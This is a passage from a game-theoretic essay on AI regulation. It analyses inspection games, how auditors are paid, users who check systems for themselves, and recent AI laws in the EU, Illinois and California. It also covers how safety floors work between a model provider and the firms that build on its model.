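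The paradox also disappears if the regulator can commit itself. If the law requires it to check slightly more than a third of developers, whatever it expects to find, then with a fine of 3 every developer does better by complying. With a fine of 6, checking slightly more than a sixth is enough. *Recursive Inspection Games* has a similar result for an inspector that has to spread a limited number of visits over a longer period. If the inspector can commit to its strategy, the other party obeys the rules as long as some visits remain. But that party can count the visits, so it knows when it can no longer be caught.

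These results assume that users adopt the technology. When three quarters of developers comply, users adopt it unless an unsafe system harms them more than three times as much as a safe one helps them. If it harms them five times as much, they adopt only when more than five sixths of developers comply, which requires a net reward above 6. With a smaller reward, users don't adopt, so regulators have no violators to catch and developers have no reason to comply. Even when unsafe systems are only slightly harmful, the market can get stuck in this state if too few users adopt at the start.

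Even when users do adopt, the mixed equilibrium may describe only an average over time. In some of the evolutionary simulations by Alalawi and colleagues, the shares of developers who comply and regulators who enforce keep cycling. Violations spread until enforcement becomes profitable, enforcement spreads until developers comply, and then regulators stop enforcing.

### Experiments on penalties and inspections

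Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the paradox with 196 people in a laboratory in Leipzig. Half could steal from one another, gaining 5 points per theft. The others could each pay 5 points to inspect one potential thief, and earned 10 points if they detected a theft. The penalty for a detected theft was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. In equilibrium, people would steal 50% of the time at either penalty, and the inspection rate would fall from 83% to 20% when the penalty rose.

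In the experiment, the higher penalty reduced both inspections and thefts, and the odds of a theft were about a third as high as with the low penalty. Inspectors responded in the predicted direction, but too weakly. With the low penalty, they inspected less than 83% of the time, and theft was above 50%. With the high penalty, they inspected more than 20% of the time, and theft was below 50%.

Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully rational strategists. Another reason may be that the participants had only 15 rounds at each penalty level, with new partners every round, and saw only the decisions of people they were matched with. An inspector could easily fail to notice how rare theft had become. A professional regulator has years to adjust and sees much more of its industry, so it might come closer to the equilibrium. But a regulator that oversees only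 a handful of large developers may see too few violations to learn much.

*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an experiment with 675 people in groups of three. One member of each group could take about €9 that would otherwise go to the Red Cross. Another, the enforcer, chose the probability of detecting this, between 25% and 85%, and paid more for a higher probability. The enforcer earned nothing by catching anyone, much like the regulator in the model without rewards, so a purely selfish enforcer would always have chosen 25%.

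When a participant had chosen the penalty, enforcers chose higher probabilities of detection for higher penalties, the opposite of the pattern in the inspection game. When a computer had drawn the penalty at random, its size did not affect their choice. So people may enforce rules without a reward, and they may treat a harsh penalty as a sign that the rule matters rather than as a substitute for checking. Potential takers, who saw the penalty but not the probability of detection, guessed about the same probability whatever the penalty. A regulator that checks more often after a fine goes up may therefore deter developers little more unless it tells them about the extra checks.

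Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that the paradox can fail even without such motives, because populations are finite. In their evolutionary model of citizens and inspectors, the shares playing each strategy circle the equilibrium forever if both groups are infinitely large. In finite groups, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies, and it doesn't return because nobody is left to copy it from. Crime is more likely to die out when penalties are either high or barely larger than the gain from the crime, and most likely to take over when they are in between.

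If there are very few inspectors, the penalty no longer matters. The inspectors then adapt much faster than the citizens, so the outcome depends on the initial crime rate. If that rate is too low to make inspections worthwhile, all the inspectors stop inspecting and crime takes over. If it is higher, they all inspect and crime disappears.

These results hold only if a strategy that dies out never returns. A developer can think of skipping its tests without having seen a rival do it, so the model gives little reason to expect a compliant industry to stay compliant. It does illustrate how a low rate of violations can lead a small regulator to drop the checks that keep the rate low.

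### Users who trust only a good record

In the second remedy that Alalawi and colleagues study, users can see whether a regulator has a good record of enforcement, and they adopt an AI system only if the regulator has one. A regulator that stops enforcing loses its funding, b, because that funding depends on adoption. If all users behave this way and all developers comply, a regulator will enforce as long as b is greater than k.

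With the earlier numbers, a funding level of 4 and no net reward for catching violators, every regulator enforces, because enforcing costs 1 and secures the funding. The fine of 3 then makes every developer comply. Unlike the reward, the funding still gives regulators a reason to enforce when there are no violators left to catch.

The remedy fails when enforcement is too expensive. In simulations with funding of 4, it worked when enforcement cost 0.5 but not when it cost 5, because a good record was then worth less than the enforcement needed to earn it. At the higher cost, a large reward for catching violators could bring back some enforcement, but only in cycles, and only if an unsafe system still did users more good than harm. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for the most advanced AI, because regulators need a lot of computing power and scarce specialists.

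In that situation, users' caution can also make them worse off. If an unsafe system is still of some use to them, they would gain by adopting it even without a working regulator, but users who insist on a good record do not adopt it.

Enough users also have to check the record before adopting. In the example, regulators have no reason to enforce unless more than a quarter of users adopt when they see a good record. Even if every regulator enforces, developers will comply only if more than a third of users adopt. The model leaves out users who adopt regardless of the record, which makes these conditions easier to meet. Once every regulator enforces, such users do as well as the cautious ones without having to check anything. If they become common, a regulator can stop enforcing and keep most of its funding.

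### Two ways to pay an auditor

Much depends on how users or governments judge a private regulator's record. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) warns that ranking private regulators by the violators they catch can have the same effect as paying them a bounty for each one, and that bounties can leave an industry with no effective oversight.

In their model, every developer has to use a private auditor, which they call a private regulator. Auditors first decide whether to be thorough or careless. A thorough auditor catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, but loses 1 per developer without government support. A careless one catches nobody and breaks even. The developers see which kind of auditor they have before deciding whether to develop safely. An auditor that catches an unsafe developer slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

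The government wants thorough auditors but cannot tell them from careless ones, so paying all of them the same amount would achieve nothing. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. One is a bounty for catching unsafe developers. The other, which they call a vigilant incentive, pays every auditor but takes the money back from those that let an unsafe developer through. If either payment is 1.2, the auditors' payoffs are:

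| Developers are | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Suppose the threat of being slowed down is enough to make developers act safely under a thorough auditor, but they act unsafely under a careless one. With a bounty, a thorough auditor then catches nobody and loses 1, so auditors choose to be careless and developers act unsafely. Raising the bounty does not help, because a thorough auditor still never collects it. With the vigilant incentive, a thorough auditor gets 0.2 and a careless one gets 0, so auditors do better by being thorough.

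Yet in the earlier example, a reward for catching violators kept a third of regulators enforcing. The results differ because developers in the model of Alalawi and colleagues don't know whether their regulator will enforce, so some take the risk and some of those are fined. In the model of Bova and colleagues, no developer takes a risk with an auditor it knows to be thorough. A reward could therefore be useful for surprise inspections, but it is poorly suited to an auditor whose staff and methods are known to developers.

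Bova and colleagues have further objections to bounties. An auditor that finds no violations could invent or exaggerate some. Bounties might also set auditors against the companies they audit, which employ many advocates of AI safety.

The vigilant incentive depends on somebody else discovering what the auditor missed, and the table assumes this always happens. If the government learns of only a quarter of missed violations, a careless auditor keeps its payment three quarters of the time, and the payment has to exceed 4, rather than 1, to make thoroughness worthwhile. For harms that are rare or take years to appear, the necessary payment could be very large. Auditors may also avoid a business where one missed violation can cost them their income.

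Auditors can become careless under this scheme too. Once developers are used to being safe whatever their auditor does, a careless auditor gets a payoff of 1.2 and a thorough one only 0.2, so more auditors become careless and unsafe development can return. This is one reason some auditors remain careless in the simulations even where thorough audits would deter unsafe development.

A payment of 1.2 also fails to keep auditors thorough if developers are unsafe whether or not auditors are thorough. When both competitors are unsafe, an auditor keeps its payment only if it catches both, which a thorough auditor does only 36% of the time. Bova and colleagues consider this an advantage of private auditors over a government regulator that always inspects. In their model, developers ignore thorough auditors mainly when the risk is low and speed is valuable, and slowing them down would then do more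 harm than good. But they also find that over-regulation stops being an important concern once enough of the harm falls on the public, so their argument for private auditors over a government regulator is much weaker for the most dangerous models.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), the published version of the paper, calls bounties "adversarial incentives" and reports that combining them with vigilant incentives only weakens the vigilant incentives. It also finds that vigilant incentives do less good in a market of about ten AI companies than in one of 50. This is a concern for the most capable models, because only a few companies train them.

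### Users who check for themselves

Users can also check AI systems directly, for example by verifying a model's answers or reading an audit report. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a user who deals with the same developer repeatedly, and defines trust as checking less often. Some users always adopt the system, some never do, and others check every round and stop using it if it turns out to be unsafe. Two further strategies involve less checking. One kind of user checks until the system has been safe for three rounds in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time. The other kind also drops to checking a quarter of the time, but does so after three unsafe rounds, when it is no longer using the system.

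In the main simulations, a sale is worth 4 to the developer, safety costs it 0.5 and the fine is only 0.1. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round from any user who adopts. An unsafe one earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks. It earns 3.9 only once from a user who checks, an average of 0.39 over ten rounds. If all users adopt at first, safety earns the developer more once about 11% of them check. The fine is far too small to deter unsafe developers by itself, so the small minority of users who check protect the rest.

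But each user would rather leave the checking to others. A user's payoff per round is 4 from a safe system and −0.8 from an unsafe one. Checking every round avoids an average loss of 0.72 per round if the developer is unsafe, and avoids no loss if it is safe. If each check lowers the payoff by 0.1, checking every round therefore beats blind trust only when more than 14% of developers are unsafe. For a user who checks less often after three safe rounds, the threshold is about 7%. If each check lowers the payoff by more than 0.72, neither strategy can beat blind trust.

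This is an inspection game with users as the inspectors, and the paradox of penalties applies again. Suppose users either check every round or trust blindly. Raising the fine from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces the share of users who have to check from 11% to 6%, but it does not change the share of unsafe developers at which checking becomes worthwhile. Only a fine above 0.5, the cost of safety, makes developers comply when nobody checks.

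The simulations fit these calculations fairly well. When players copied their more successful peers and checking reduced a user's payoff only slightly, nearly all developers became safe. When a check reduced the payoff by 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it reduced the payoff by 1, users first stopped checking, developers then took advantage of them, and finally users abandoned the technology.

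Bashir and colleagues also simulated players that learn from their own trial and error. Most of the simulated developers stayed safe at higher checking costs, because players occasionally tried strategies at random and so some users always kept checking. When players chose at random 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers were still safe when a check cost 2.

Bashir and colleagues conclude that AI will be both safe and widely used only if checks are affordable and the fine is larger than the cost of safety. Their simulations suggest that cheap checks can make up for a fine that is too small. The model is less informative about whether a large fine can make up for expensive checks, because it assumes that every developer that sells an unsafe system pays the fine, even if no user has checked it, so the regulator has no decision to make. If the regulator enforced the rules only a third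 of the time, a fine of 3 would deter no better than a fine of 1 that was always imposed.

Checks by users also cover only harms that users can detect and care about. A company can find out whether a model makes mistakes in its accounts, but it would struggle to find out whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon. The model would be just as useful to the company either way. For such harms, e is positive, and customers will buy the model whether or not the developer has complied. Their caution therefore gives neither the developer nor the regulator a reason to do its job.

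## Laws that order tests and audits

When customers have no reason to care whether a developer has tested, someone else has to demand the tests. A legislature can set duties and penalties before developers make their choices, and it can order checks that a regulator might later prefer to skip.

### When the regulator moves first

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) describes AI regulation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower sees that choice before making its own. The leader works out how the follower would respond to each choice and picks the one that leads to the best outcome for itself. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player takes the other's choice as given.

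Suppose a developer can test a model at a cost of 1, or skip the tests and pay a fine of 3 if the regulator checks. A check costs the regulator 1. An untested model does 5 units of harm if nobody checks and 2 if the regulator finds the problem in time, and the regulator counts this harm as its own loss. The first number in each cell is the regulator's payoff:

| | Developer tests | Developer skips tests |
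|---|---|---|
| Regulator checks | −1, −1 | −3, −3 |
| Regulator does not check | 0, −1 | −5, 0 |

If both choose at the same time, they are in an inspection game. The regulator checks a third of the time, the developer tests two thirds of the time, and the regulator expects a payoff of −1.67. If the regulator instead commits to checking slightly more than a third of the time, the developer always tests, as in the previous section, and the regulator's expected payoff rises to about −0.33.

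At exactly one third the developer would be indifferent. Zhang and colleagues assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. The leader then does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, because it could always commit to the strategy it plays there. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the leader gets the same result with or without commitment. Commitment is useful here only because the regulator's and developer's interests are not strictly opposed.

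Either the regulator or the developer can be the leader. Zhang and colleagues propose one order of play for civil uses of AI and the reverse for safety-critical and military uses. A developer leads when it releases a model before any rule exists, and the regulator then has to decide whether to withdraw a model that millions of people already use. If withdrawing the model would harm the public more than leaving it available, the developer keeps it on the market.

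A law makes the regulator a leader only if it binds the regulator as well as the developer. Enforcers have some discretion over most penalties. The European Commission may fine a developer under the EU's AI Act but doesn't have to, and in Illinois only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties. But Illinois has removed the discretion over checking by requiring large developers to hire an auditor every year.

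### What four instruments cost a developer

| Instrument | What a developer has to do | Largest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | evaluate its most capable models and reduce serious risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | in force for general-purpose models |
| Illinois SB 315 | publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | signed in July; audits start in 2028 |
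| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | nothing, unless it wants an audit | none for declining an audit | both signed; SB 813 takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | keep a promise to have internal controls and an outside auditor | none | signed in September |

The AI Act (2024) places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. The developers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the Commission impose fines from August 2026.

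A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If testing costs €100 million and the fine is the only consequence of not testing, the developer will test only if it thinks the chance of the fine is above 100/600, or one in six. But the Commission might impose less than the maximum. If the developer expects a fine of €200 million, the chance has to be above one half, and if it expects a fine below €100 million, it won't test even if the fine is certain. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model. If that would cost the developer €1.4 billion on top of the maximum fine, a chance above one in 20 is enough. The maximum fine is always at least €15 million, but this minimum matters only to developers with a turnover below €500 million, and it is too small to make one of them pay €100 million for testing.

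Illinois was the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large developers, and the first to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The bill passed the two chambers by 52 votes to 5 and 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that have annual revenues above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. From January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and have an auditor check every year that it has met these duties.

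For the smallest company that the audit duty covers, a first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. The hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion would hardly notice it, and even a certain fine of $3 million would not persuade it to spend €100 million on tests. The Attorney General could seek a penalty for each violation, but it would take more than 30 violations to reach $100 million. (The penalties go into a fund of the Attorney General's, and developers pay the state's costs of running the Act, so enforcement may be less of a drain on the regulator than in the models of the previous section.)

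If the Illinois Act leads to more testing, it will probably be because of the information it makes public. A large developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators by the time it releases a new model. It also has to publish each audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Customers and rivals can react to this information, though whether a rival then tests as well depends on the game between them. Developers that copy each other can also use the published record, which is more reliable than rumours.

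The Act leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer. It lists ten topics that the framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside assessors, but it doesn't set a minimum amount of testing. A developer that promises little can therefore pass its audit easily. Penalties for violating its own framework also discourage a developer from making ambitious promises, though a weak framework will look bad beside a rival's stronger one.

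Audits are voluntary under California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it the first AI safety law of its kind in the country in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, although Illinois had made audits compulsory two months earlier. SB 813's companion, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

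SB 813 gives a developer one legal reason to pay for an audit. If somebody sues over harm done by a model, the fact that an audit took place under the state's standards is relevant but doesn't settle the case. An earlier draft in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) offered a much stronger reason, because courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

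Suppose a developer expects a claim for $100 million and has a 50% chance of losing. If the presumption reduced that chance to 20%, certification would be worth $30 million. If an audit that is merely relevant reduces it to 45%, the audit is worth $5 million, and a developer that would have paid $10 million for a certificate no longer does. The presumption would have worked like a flat subsidy for certification, but the money would have come from injured people, who would have lost cases they could have won. Because it would have rewarded the certificate rather than the care behind it, developers would also have had good reason to look for a lenient certifier. By dropping the presumption, the legislature weakened both the demand for audits and the incentive to seek lenient certifiers.

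The White House accord has no legal force. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Associated Press and Forbes report that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Breaking these promises lowers a company's T or P only by what it loses in reputation or in the government's favour. That loss could be large because these companies want a lot from the administration, but it depends on whether anyone finds out and whether the administration minds.

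The accord probably can't replace an Illinois audit either. The state's Act lets a developer comply by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated, but only if that document requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own. A federal guidance document that qualified would become enforceable in Illinois, because a developer that chose to follow it and fell short would violate the Act.

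### When the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk

A legislature that orders testing has to decide how much to require. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) study how a regulator should choose the amount when developers are more optimistic about the risk than the rest of society and the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

The model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its system to everybody or test it on a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer either releases the system to everybody or withdraws it. Each person's use of the system does some harm to everyone, but the developer bears only its own share of that harm.

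In a simple example, a society has ten people, one of whom is the developer. Each user pays 5 for the system, which is all it is worth to them. Each user is expected to cause a harm of 0.8 to each of the ten people, or 8 in total. This is more than the system is worth to the user, so it should stay off the market. Without regulation the developer releases it, because it receives 5 per user and bears only 0.8 of the harm.

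The regulator could charge the developer for the harm that the other nine people actually suffer. This works if the developer shares society's expectations, because it then expects to pay 7.2 and suffer 0.8 itself, so it withdraws the system. But if it expects a harm of only 0.2 per person, it expects to pay 1.8 and suffer 0.2, so it releases the system and finds out that it was wrong only after the harm is done. Making developers liable for damages has the same weakness.

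A tax on the harm society expects, paid in advance, avoids this problem in the second period. The developer knows it will pay 7.2 per user and receive 5, whatever it thinks of the risk. More generally, a regulator that considers a release harmful can take the whole price in tax.

An advance tax fails in the first period, when the developer chooses the size of the trial. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well and full release to follow, so it values the trial more than the regulator does and exposes more people to the system. Suppose a trial with m users reveals the risk with probability √m/100, the harm from each user's access exceeds the system's value to that user by 1 unit, and the regulator values the information at 10,000. The regulator wants to maximise 100√m − m, so it prefers a trial with 2,500 users, which has a 50% chance of revealing the risk. A developer that pays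 for all the expected harm but values the information at 15,000 maximises 150√m − m and wants 5,625 users.

An extra tax of 0.5 per trial user cuts the optimistic developer's trial to 2,500 users. But the same tax would cut the trial of a developer that shares the regulator's estimate from 2,500 users to 1,111. No single rate is right for both, so the regulator has to compromise. Asking developers what they believe doesn't help, because the ideal tax is higher for optimists and so they would all claim to be pessimists.

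Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose to regulate the trial and the release directly. If the expected harm is small, the regulator permits full release at once. Otherwise it limits the trial, to 2,500 users in their example, and decides after seeing the results whether the developer may release the system to everyone. Developers who don't pay for the harm they do to others want a trial at least as large as the regulator does, so they all run the largest trial allowed, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes.

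The rule also works if a developer can't pay for all the damage it causes. In that case, a tax on actual harm fails even when everybody agrees about the risk, because the developer ignores any damage beyond what it can pay. An advance tax still leads the developer to make the right decision about full release, but it also leads to trials that are too large.

The limit works where a tax at a constant rate per user fails, but a tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer whose trial exceeded 2,500 users would have the same effect.

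In this model, a trial is a small release that can itself hurt people, and the regulator worries that it will be too big. Guerreiro and colleagues also count red-teaming, in which experts search an AI system for weaknesses, as a trial. But private red-teaming does little harm to the public, and the usual complaint is that developers do too little of it, which an upper limit can't fix. The release decision can help, because a developer that has learned nothing about the risk of a risky system won't get permission to sell it.

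Some of the assumptions fit advanced AI poorly. In the model, the developer has no rival, so nobody gains by finishing a trial early. Withdrawing a system is also assumed to prevent all harm from it in the second period, which is impossible if the developer has published the system for anyone to download. The model measures success by society's beliefs, so if a developer is optimistic because it knows its system better than the regulator does, the rule will sometimes keep a useful product off the market.

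None of the four instruments has both parts of this rule. The AI Act lets the Commission order a general-purpose model off the market but doesn't require developers to get the Commission's permission before releasing it. The Illinois Act requires developers to publish their risk assessments by the time of release but gives nobody the power to stop the release. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that banning only the most dangerous systems would also be insufficient, because developers would still try out moderately risky ones on too many people.

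### How large a penalty a voluntary scheme can impose

A voluntary scheme can threaten a penalty larger than the value of membership and still attract developers that intend to follow the rules, because they care only about the risk of being punished by mistake. A developer that is certain to incur the penalty would refuse to join.

Let V be the value of membership, C the cost of following the rules, F the penalty and e the probability that an honest member receives it by mistake. Staying out is worth 0, so an honest developer joins if V − C − eF is positive, which means the penalty must be smaller than (V − C)/e. If the scheme never punishes honest members, the penalty has no upper limit.

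The penalty F also has a lower limit, because members must not gain by cheating. Suppose a cheat saves C, gains a further G, spends H on hiding the violation and receives the penalty with probability d. Following the rules is then better if F is larger than (G + C − H)/(d − e). These conditions come from *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a 2026 draft that the online forum LessWrong rejected under its rule against machine-written posts, but the algebra is easy to check by hand.

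With the draft's illustrative numbers (V = 0.48, C = 0.20, G = 0.35, H = 0.10, d = 50% and e = 6%), the penalty has to be between 1.02 and 4.67. Every penalty in this range is more than twice the value of membership, yet honest developers still join. If the rate of mistakes, e, rises to 20%, the penalty has to be above 1.5 to deter cheating and below 1.4 to attract honest members, so no penalty does both. A scheme with vague rules or unreliable tests could have this problem, and raising the penalty would only drive honest developers away.

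The value of membership may also depend on who else has joined. In the draft, this value is 0.8 times the share of the most advanced AI capacity that the scheme covers and can verify. With a penalty of 1.46, joining is worthwhile only if that share is above 36%. Developers are then in a stag hunt, and a scheme that starts too small may never grow.

The White House accord has no formal penalty, so it is far below the upper limit. Six companies could sign it at little risk, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether they intend to comply. A compulsory law can carry larger penalties than a voluntary scheme because developers lose more by staying out. To avoid the AI Act, a developer has to give up its European customers. If that loss is 2 in the units of the example, the upper limit on the penalty rises from 4.67 to 38.

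### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois the developer chooses its auditor and pays for the audit, under conditions set by the Illinois General Assembly. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor must have access to technical experts in the safety of such models. The report must list the auditor's conflicts of interest. California's SB 813 likewise allows auditors to accept payment from the companies they assess, if it is at market rates and does not depend on the result.

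These conditions protect this year's fee but not next year's contract. Suppose that an auditor expects to earn $2 million a year from a developer for the next five years, and that a critical report would raise the chance of losing the whole $10 million by 50 percentage points. Honesty then costs the auditor $5 million on average. If a lenient report has a one-in-ten chance of coming to light, the auditor will be honest only if exposure would cost it more than $50 million. An auditor with two such clients has only $20 million to lose. (All these figures are hypothetical, but few companies are large enough to need an audit, so an auditor may well depend on one or two of them.)

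The Illinois Act fines only developers and sets no penalty for careless auditors. California could be stricter with auditors that seek its approval. Under SB 813, the state can suspend or end an auditor's designation for reasons such as misleading reports or conflicts of interest. The version of AB 1405 summarised by CalMatters bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a client during an audit, and lets the state remove offenders from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General. The vigilant incentive of Bova and colleagues would take back an auditor's fee when a dangerous model passes an audit, but neither state does this.

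Better detection would help more than a larger penalty if auditors have little to lose. In the example, if a second team repeated enough audits to expose half of all lenient reports, exposure would have to cost the auditor only $10 million to deter leniency, which is less than its two clients are worth. But detection requires someone else to see what the auditor saw. The Illinois Act allows developers to restrict note-taking and copying, to make auditors work on the company's premises, and to redact trade secrets and security details from the published report. State agencies are also entitled only to the redacted report, although the Act provides for the possibility that they hold an unredacted copy.

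A regulator could also choose the auditor and collect the fee from the developer. The auditor would then have no need to please the developer to win the next contract. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, so it could collect the fee by raising that charge. But the regulator would need to know which auditors are competent, which is hard to judge in such a young profession. California's agency has until 1 January 2028 to work out its criteria, and the Illinois audit duty begins the same day.

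## A model provider and the firms that build on its model

People often use an AI model through a product made by a company that didn't train it. A travel agency may run its chatbot on a general-purpose model, and a hospital and a law firm may adapt the same model to their own work. The company that trains the model (the provider) can make it safer for all of them, and each firm that adapts it (a downstream firm) can make its own product safer still. The provider and a downstream firm can also leave safety work to each other, so a rule for one may change what the other does.

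### How a weak floor can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a chain with one provider and, in most of the paper, one downstream firm. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing that either of them works on:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the provider's model, the firm's finished product or both.
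2. The provider and the firm agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The provider brings the model to some level of safety.
4. The firm adds to it.
5. They sell the product and split the revenue, which is higher for a safer product.

Either side can give up instead, and then both get nothing. Selling below the floor is not an option.

In the paper's worked example, a product with safety x earns a revenue of x, and each side's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose they split the revenue equally. The firm moves last, so its choice is solved first. Each extra unit of safety earns it 0.5, and its marginal cost after adding y is 2y, so it stops at y = 0.25, however safe the provider's model already is. The provider can predict this, faces the same trade-off, and also adds 0.25. The product's safety is therefore 0.5, and each side earns a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

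The regulator then sets a floor of 0.49 for the finished product only. The product is already safer than that, but the firm now has to fill any gap below 0.49. If the provider adds nothing, the firm can add the whole 0.49 at a cost of 0.2401. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it keeps 0.0049, which is slightly better than giving up. The provider gets 0.245 without adding any safety, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

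The same method gives the results for other floors:

| Floor | Provider adds | Product's safety | Provider's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| product 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| product 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| model 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| model 0.5, product 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Any safety floor between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the product lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by a quarter. This range widens as the provider's share of the revenue grows, starting at 0.45 with a 20% share and at about 0.30 with an 80% share.

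Laufer calls such a rule a tool for the provider to "offload the safety burden onto the downstream specialist", according to PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*. The article gives third-party safety audits as an example of what a provider might cut.

A floor can backfire even if the provider only slightly reduces its safety work. Suppose it contributes 0.23 to the product's safety instead of 0.25. Without a floor, the product's safety would fall by 0.02. With a floor of 0.49, it falls by only 0.01 because the firm makes up the rest. The provider had chosen 0.25 because, without a floor, a slightly smaller contribution would have lost it as much revenue as it saved in costs. The floor halves the lost revenue, so the provider now gains by contributing less.

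This reasoning applies well beyond the example. In a version where both sides also invest in performance, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor backfires if costs are quadratic and both sides would put some work into safety and some into performance without regulation. (Their theorem places the floor just below the provider's own contribution, which looks like a slip for the safety of the finished product. In the example, a floor of 0.24 would never affect anybody.)

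The condition excludes markets where customers pay nothing for safety. In those markets the unregulated level of safety is zero, so no floor can lower it. A floor therefore risks backfiring mainly for the kinds of safety that customers already pay for, such as accurate medical answers. The risk is much lower for removing a model's ability to help a stranger build a weapon, because few customers would pay for that.

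Letting the two sides choose the split after they learn of the floor doesn't prevent the problem. In the paper's version of the example, they choose the split that maximises their total payoff, which gives the provider 87.75% of the revenue. Each then adds 0.245, and safety still falls to 0.49. Some floors also backfired in simulations with two other bargaining rules.

### Floors that commit both sides

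Without regulation, the provider and the firm would both be better off if each added 0.5. But if the provider did so, the firm would gain by adding only 0.25. Multiplying the payoffs by 16 gives whole numbers, with the provider's payoff first:

| | Firm adds 0.5 | Firm adds 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider adds 0.5 | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| Provider adds 0.25 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The provider can't escape it by moving first, because the firm adds 0.25 either way.

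A floor of 0.5 for the model and 1 for the product prevents both companies from choosing the smaller contribution. Each then gets 4 instead of 3, so each would give up as much as 1 to have such a rule. Laufer and colleagues call this kind of regulation a commitment device and suggest that it may help explain why some companies ask to be regulated.

A single floor doesn't have this effect in the example. A floor of 1 for the product alone makes the product just as safe, but the provider does only enough to stop the firm from giving up and keeps the whole gain. A floor for the model alone also raises safety but leaves the provider worse off than before. In either case, one side has a reason to oppose the rule.

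Laufer and colleagues prove that floors slightly above the unregulated levels benefit both sides under conditions similar to those for backfiring. The proof doesn't cover cases where work on safety makes work on performance much cheaper, since the market may then already encourage enough of both. It also doesn't establish how high the floors can go. In the example, floors of 1 and 2 would leave both sides with nothing. Lawmakers who give duties to both ends of the chain, as the EU did in its AI Act, still have to set them at a suitable level.

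### Firms that compete and bargain over fees

The game in Tsoy's paper has one model provider and at least two competing downstream firms. The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for using its model. Each firm can then collect more safety data of its own, and finally the firms decide how much to sell.

Accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, cost the firms money through fines or a damaged reputation. The provider doesn't pay these costs directly, but it invests in safety because it can charge the firms more for a safer model.

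Each unit of data costs a firm the same but prevents fewer accidents than the last. A firm therefore has a target beyond which more data isn't worth the cost, and the provider's data counts toward that target. If the target is 10 units and the provider's data is worth 2 units to the firm, the firm collects 8. If the provider's data is worth 4, the firm collects 6, and the product is just as safe.

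The provider's data is less useful to each firm than the firm's own, but it helps all of them at once. Suppose there are eight firms, data costs 1 per unit, and x units of the provider's data save each firm √x. Going from 4 units to 16 costs the provider 12 and raises each firm's savings from 2 to 4. The firms save 16 more in total, so the industry would gain 4. But a provider that captures half of the savings through its fees gets back only 8, so it stays at 4 units. The firms would be willing to pay the remaining 4 together, but each negotiates separately.

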